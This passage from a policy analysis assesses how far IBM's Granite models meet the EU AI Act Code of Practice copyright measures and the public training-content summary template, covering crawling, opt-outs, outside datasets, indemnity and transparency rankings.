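| 1.1 Policy | Describe its copyright policy in a single document and assign responsibility for it | Internal data reviews, but no copyright policy |
| 1.2 Lawful crawling | Respect paywalls and other access controls, and stay away from sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers | A blocklist of web addresses known to share pirated or harmful material |
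| 1.3 Rights reservations | Obey robots.txt and other established machine-readable opt-outs, and publish information about its crawlers | A crawler that checks robots.txt for every URL |
| 1.4 Infringing output | Use technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces training content, and prohibit infringing uses or, for open models, warn users about them | Protection for watsonx customers against copyright claims |
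| 1.5 Complaints | Give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain electronically | General feedback and security channels |

IBM does not appear to have published a copyright policy for Granite. This is weak evidence of noncompliance, because the Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary of their policy. IBM could have a complete private policy.

The missing complaints contact is more serious, since the Code requires signatories to make information about such a contact easily accessible and to handle copyright complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* page, an obvious place for one, has neither a copyright contact nor a complaints form. IBM takes security reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws, and user feedback through GitHub and Hugging Face. An author who suspects that IBM trained Granite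 on a pirated book could post a comment there, but IBM describes these as channels for bugs and feature requests.

### IBM's own crawling

IBM's blocklist serves much the same purpose as the Code's rule on piracy sites. But IBM describes it as a data-processing step, which removes material after collection, whereas signatories commit not to crawl the sites at all. IBM has not said whether it also avoids crawling them, whether its list includes the sites that European courts and authorities have identified, or how its crawler treats paywalls.

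IBM removes source code repositories that lack a permissive licence (one that allows reuse with few restrictions). None of the five measures specifically requires this.

IBM's practice on rights reservations is easier to match to the Code. IBM says its crawler checks every address against robots.txt, the best-known opt-out, which website owners use to list pages that crawlers should avoid. The Code also requires signatories to honour other machine-readable opt-outs that a standards body has adopted or that rightsholders widely use, and IBM has not said which of these it follows.

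An undated position paper by Ludwig and Desai, *IBM Use-case, Experiences, and Position Statement for AI-CONTROL*, gives some idea of IBM's preferences. They propose extending robots.txt so that a site can allow or refuse separate uses, such as training a model or generating synthetic data. They prefer this to the TDM Reservation Protocol, which can put an opt-out in a web server's reply to each request, because crawlers would waste traffic requesting pages they may not use. The Code encourages signatories to take part in this kind of standards work, but if the protocol counts as an established opt-out under the Code, IBM must respect it regardless of its engineers' preferences.

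IBM must also publish information about its crawlers and offer rightsholders automatic notice of changes, for example through a web feed. It told Stanford that it "often" uses the name IBMCrawlerBot, so a website owner who blocks only that name can't be sure of blocking all of IBM's crawling.

### Web data that others collected

The two crawling measures cover only crawlers that a signatory runs itself or has others run on its behalf. This is a large gap for Granite. When Stanford asked IBM for its five biggest sources of public data, IBM listed FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline first, ahead of the data it had crawled itself. Both are collections of web text that other organisations compiled.

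COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025) criticised the draft Code's focus on crawling. The association argued that crawling is only one way to acquire data and that the duty to have a copyright policy applies however a provider obtains protected works. The final Code kept the focus on crawling but says that copyright law still applies to content scraped by third parties. IBM could therefore follow both crawling measures fully and still need a policy for FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline.

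IBM told Stanford that it built Granite partly on filtered data from Common Crawl, an organisation that collects web pages and gives them away. Website owners can opt out of Common Crawl by blocking its crawler, CCBot, in robots.txt. An owner who blocked IBMCrawlerBot but not CCBot could still have pages in Granite's training data.

If IBM applies its piracy blocklist to everything it acquires, it will remove pages from the listed sites in outside datasets as well as in its own crawls. But the blocklist won't remove articles that newspapers or bloggers have published lawfully and opted out of AI training.

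IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* makes a stronger claim, that researchers "avoided copyrighted content" when collecting the data. This is hard to take literally for a model trained on trillions of tokens of web text, since copyright normally protects articles and blog posts without registration. IBM more likely avoided material it knew was pirated or restricted.

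### Does indemnity prevent infringing output?

IBM promises to cover watsonx customers against copyright claims, with no cap on the amount. IBM Research explains that this protects them from lawsuits over proprietary content that Granite "might resurface". The promise determines who pays if the model reproduces a protected text, but does not prevent the model from reproducing it.

Indemnity gives IBM a financial reason to keep infringing output rare, but measure 1.4 requires technical safeguards, and IBM has not described any aimed at copyright. IBM told Stanford that it considers seven risks when developing Granite. These include violence, deception and leaks of personal information, but not the reproduction of protected works. IBM also removes duplicate documents, which probably helps because models tend to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, though IBM gives data quality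 as its reason.

The measure's other half is easier to satisfy, because for an open model IBM only has to warn users in the documentation that they may not use it to infringe copyright. IBM publishes a Responsible Use Guide with recommended and discouraged uses, which could contain such a warning, but IBM does not mention one in its answers to Stanford.

### What the public summary must contain

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for general information about the model and its data, a list of data sources, and an account of how the provider dealt with rights reservations and illegal content. The summary covers all stages of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. The Commission does not require it to identify individual works or give the exact mix of sources, partly to protect trade secrets.

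The provider must publish the summary by the time it releases the model, on its own website and wherever it publicly distributes the model. For Granite, this includes Hugging Face. Several models can share a summary if its contents would be the same for each, so IBM might need only one for all three sizes of Granite 4.2.

IBM's answers to Stanford already contain much of the required information. The table fills in the template for Granite 3.0 8B with these answers, some of which cover the whole Granite family. Granite 3.0 8B is an older model, so IBM has until August 2027 to publish its summary.

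| Template field | What IBM has disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | IBM; trained from scratch, not derived from another model | Contact details and date of release in the EU |
| Kind and amount of data | Text, 12 trillion tokens (the template's top range starts at 10 trillion) | Nothing |
| Types of content | Shares by topic, such as finance and business at 40% and code at 7% | Kinds of text, such as press articles or fiction |
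| Latest collection date | Nothing | Month and year |
| Languages | Twelve, with English making up 80% of documents other than code | Nothing |
| Public datasets | FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline, StarCoderdata and Github Clean | Confirmation that these include every "large" dataset |
| Licensed and private data | OntoChem, Webhose, IEEE and Scale | Which suppliers own or represent the rights, and which only pass data on |
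| Crawled data | IBMCrawlerBot; respects robots.txt | Crawl dates, kinds of website, treatment of paywalls and list of top domains |
| User data | None | Nothing |
| Synthetic data | Two Mixtral models, one Phi model and two Granite code models generated it | Links to those models' summaries, if they exist |
| Other data | No new data made by people | Possibly data from outside contractors |
| Rights reservations | Signed the Code; checks robots.txt | Opt-outs that the compilers of outside datasets respected |
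| Illegal content | Piracy blocklist; filters for malware and for hateful, abusive or profane text | Any measures against child sexual abuse or terrorist material |

The template counts a public dataset as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind used for training. IBM gave Stanford its five biggest sources but not their sizes, so an outsider cannot tell whether a sixth would also qualify. IBM says its technical paper on Granite 3.0 lists the datasets in more detail and links to the public ones.

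IBM has disclosed more about its licensed data than the template requires. Providers need only state whether they have licences from rightsholders and for what kinds of content, but IBM names its four suppliers and says it pays three of them a licence fee. Its contract with the fourth, Webhose, forbids it to discuss payment.

The entry for other data is uncertain because IBM has given two different accounts. It told Stanford that it had acquired no new data made by people. IBM Research describes working with the companies DataForce and Defined.ai to collect safety data and more varied examples, and says people at Defined.ai created some of the data used to train add-ons for Granite. The accounts may refer to different models or dates. A summary for each model would show which account applies to it.

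The list of web domains is the most important omission. IBM would have to name the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. A publisher could then check the list for its own site. IBM should be able to produce this list, because Petros Zerfos, who leads its data engineering for generative AI, told IBM Research that the company tracks the origin of "the exact documents used for training".

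Even a complete list would cover only IBM's own crawling. For FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, IBM would have to give each dataset's name and a link, so a publisher would have to search those datasets itself. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list, but this is voluntary.

### A top transparency score and no summary

According to IBM Research, IBM scored 95 out of 100 on Stanford's December 2025 index, the highest score in the index's history and 23 points above the next company. Yet as of December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed Granite 4.0 H, 4.1, 4.1 Vision and 4.2 among the models that need a public summary but for which the Lab could find none.

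Stanford asked IBM 100 questions and gave a point for each sufficiently clear disclosure. IBM earned all 20 points on training data, but some of these required less than the EU does. For the point on crawling, for example, a company only had to name its crawler and explain how websites could opt out. Stanford also gave points when a company clearly explained why it could not answer, as IBM did about its contract with Webhose. Stanford's index is good evidence that IBM is unusually open, but it does not test whether a company has published the EU's template for a particular model.

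The AI Accountability Lab looks for that specific document. Its *Methodology* page explains that the Lab first judges whether a model is general-purpose, probably exceeds the compute threshold and is commercially available in the EU. The Lab then looks for the document using search engines and checks model cards, providers' legal pages and technical reports. Both results can be correct because IBM gave Stanford a great deal of information, mostly about older models, but did not put it into the EU's template for the newer ones.

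The Lab calls its list of 46 models without summaries preliminary, and it could have missed a document. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes how hard summaries are to find when providers have no agreed place to put them. But the Lab assessed a Microsoft file called "Data Summary", despite its title, because its structure resembled the template, so it would probably have accepted a similar file from IBM. The trust page where IBM presents Granite's credentials has no summary either.

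The list may also be too broad, because its entry for Granite 4.0 H does not distinguish between sizes and the smaller Tiny model may not need a summary. IBM's answers to Stanford label Tiny "7B-A1B", which indicates about one billion active parameters. That would put its training compute at roughly 7×10^22 FLOP, below the threshold for a general-purpose model.

The list also includes models from other signatories, such as Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral. But the Lab found summaries for other models from all five of these companies and none from IBM. The only other providers on the list for which it found no summaries are Almawave, ServiceNow and WRITER.

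The gap has also become harder to excuse as an early difficulty with a new requirement. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four labelled summaries, none from the best-known developers. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by 7 August, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and 80 by December.

Those 80 summaries include ones from Meta, which refused to sign the Code, and xAI, which rejected its copyright chapter. The Lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency (how fully and clearly it gives the required information) and for usefulness to people who want to act on that information. It uses 242 weighted criteria, with the heaviest weight on the list of top domains.

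| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| xAI, Grok Voice Think Fast | C+ | C |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| IBM, Granite 4.2 | No summary found | No summary found |

The grades depend partly on the Lab's own judgement. It chose the weights and counts optional fields as compulsory, so a low grade does not prove a breach of the Act. Still, a company's signature on the Code is a poor guide to the training-data summaries it publishes. Meta did not sign, but the Lab gives its summaries the same grades as most of those from Anthropic, which did.

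If the Lab is right, IBM has been late with the summary for Granite 4.2 since the model's release in August 2026, and for Granite 4.1 since April. IBM would also meet one of the criteria the Commission used to choose companies for its copyright requests. The omission would be odd, since IBM was so willing to answer Stanford's questions and says in its trust principles that technology companies must be clear about the data they used to train their AI systems.

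### The ISO certificate and the model metadata

IBM also points to a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It covers the management system for Granite's language models. IBM told Stanford that the auditor, Schellman, had direct access to the training data. The certificate is reasonable evidence that IBM has working procedures for governing Granite, and these may well include copyright checks.

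The certificate does not show that those procedures contain the Code's five measures, and it cannot replace a public summary. It also creates no presumption of compliance, because ISO 42001 is not a European harmonised standard.

IBM's model metadata is closer to what the Act requires. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes machine-readable JSON files that IBM released about the Granite 4.0 models and their datasets. IBM calls the files a first step towards a full "bill of materials" for each model and says they let developers generate documentation instantly. The files could help IBM fill in much of the template for Granite 4.0, but IBM would still have to add any missing fields, such as the list of top domains, and publish the result on its website and alongside the model.
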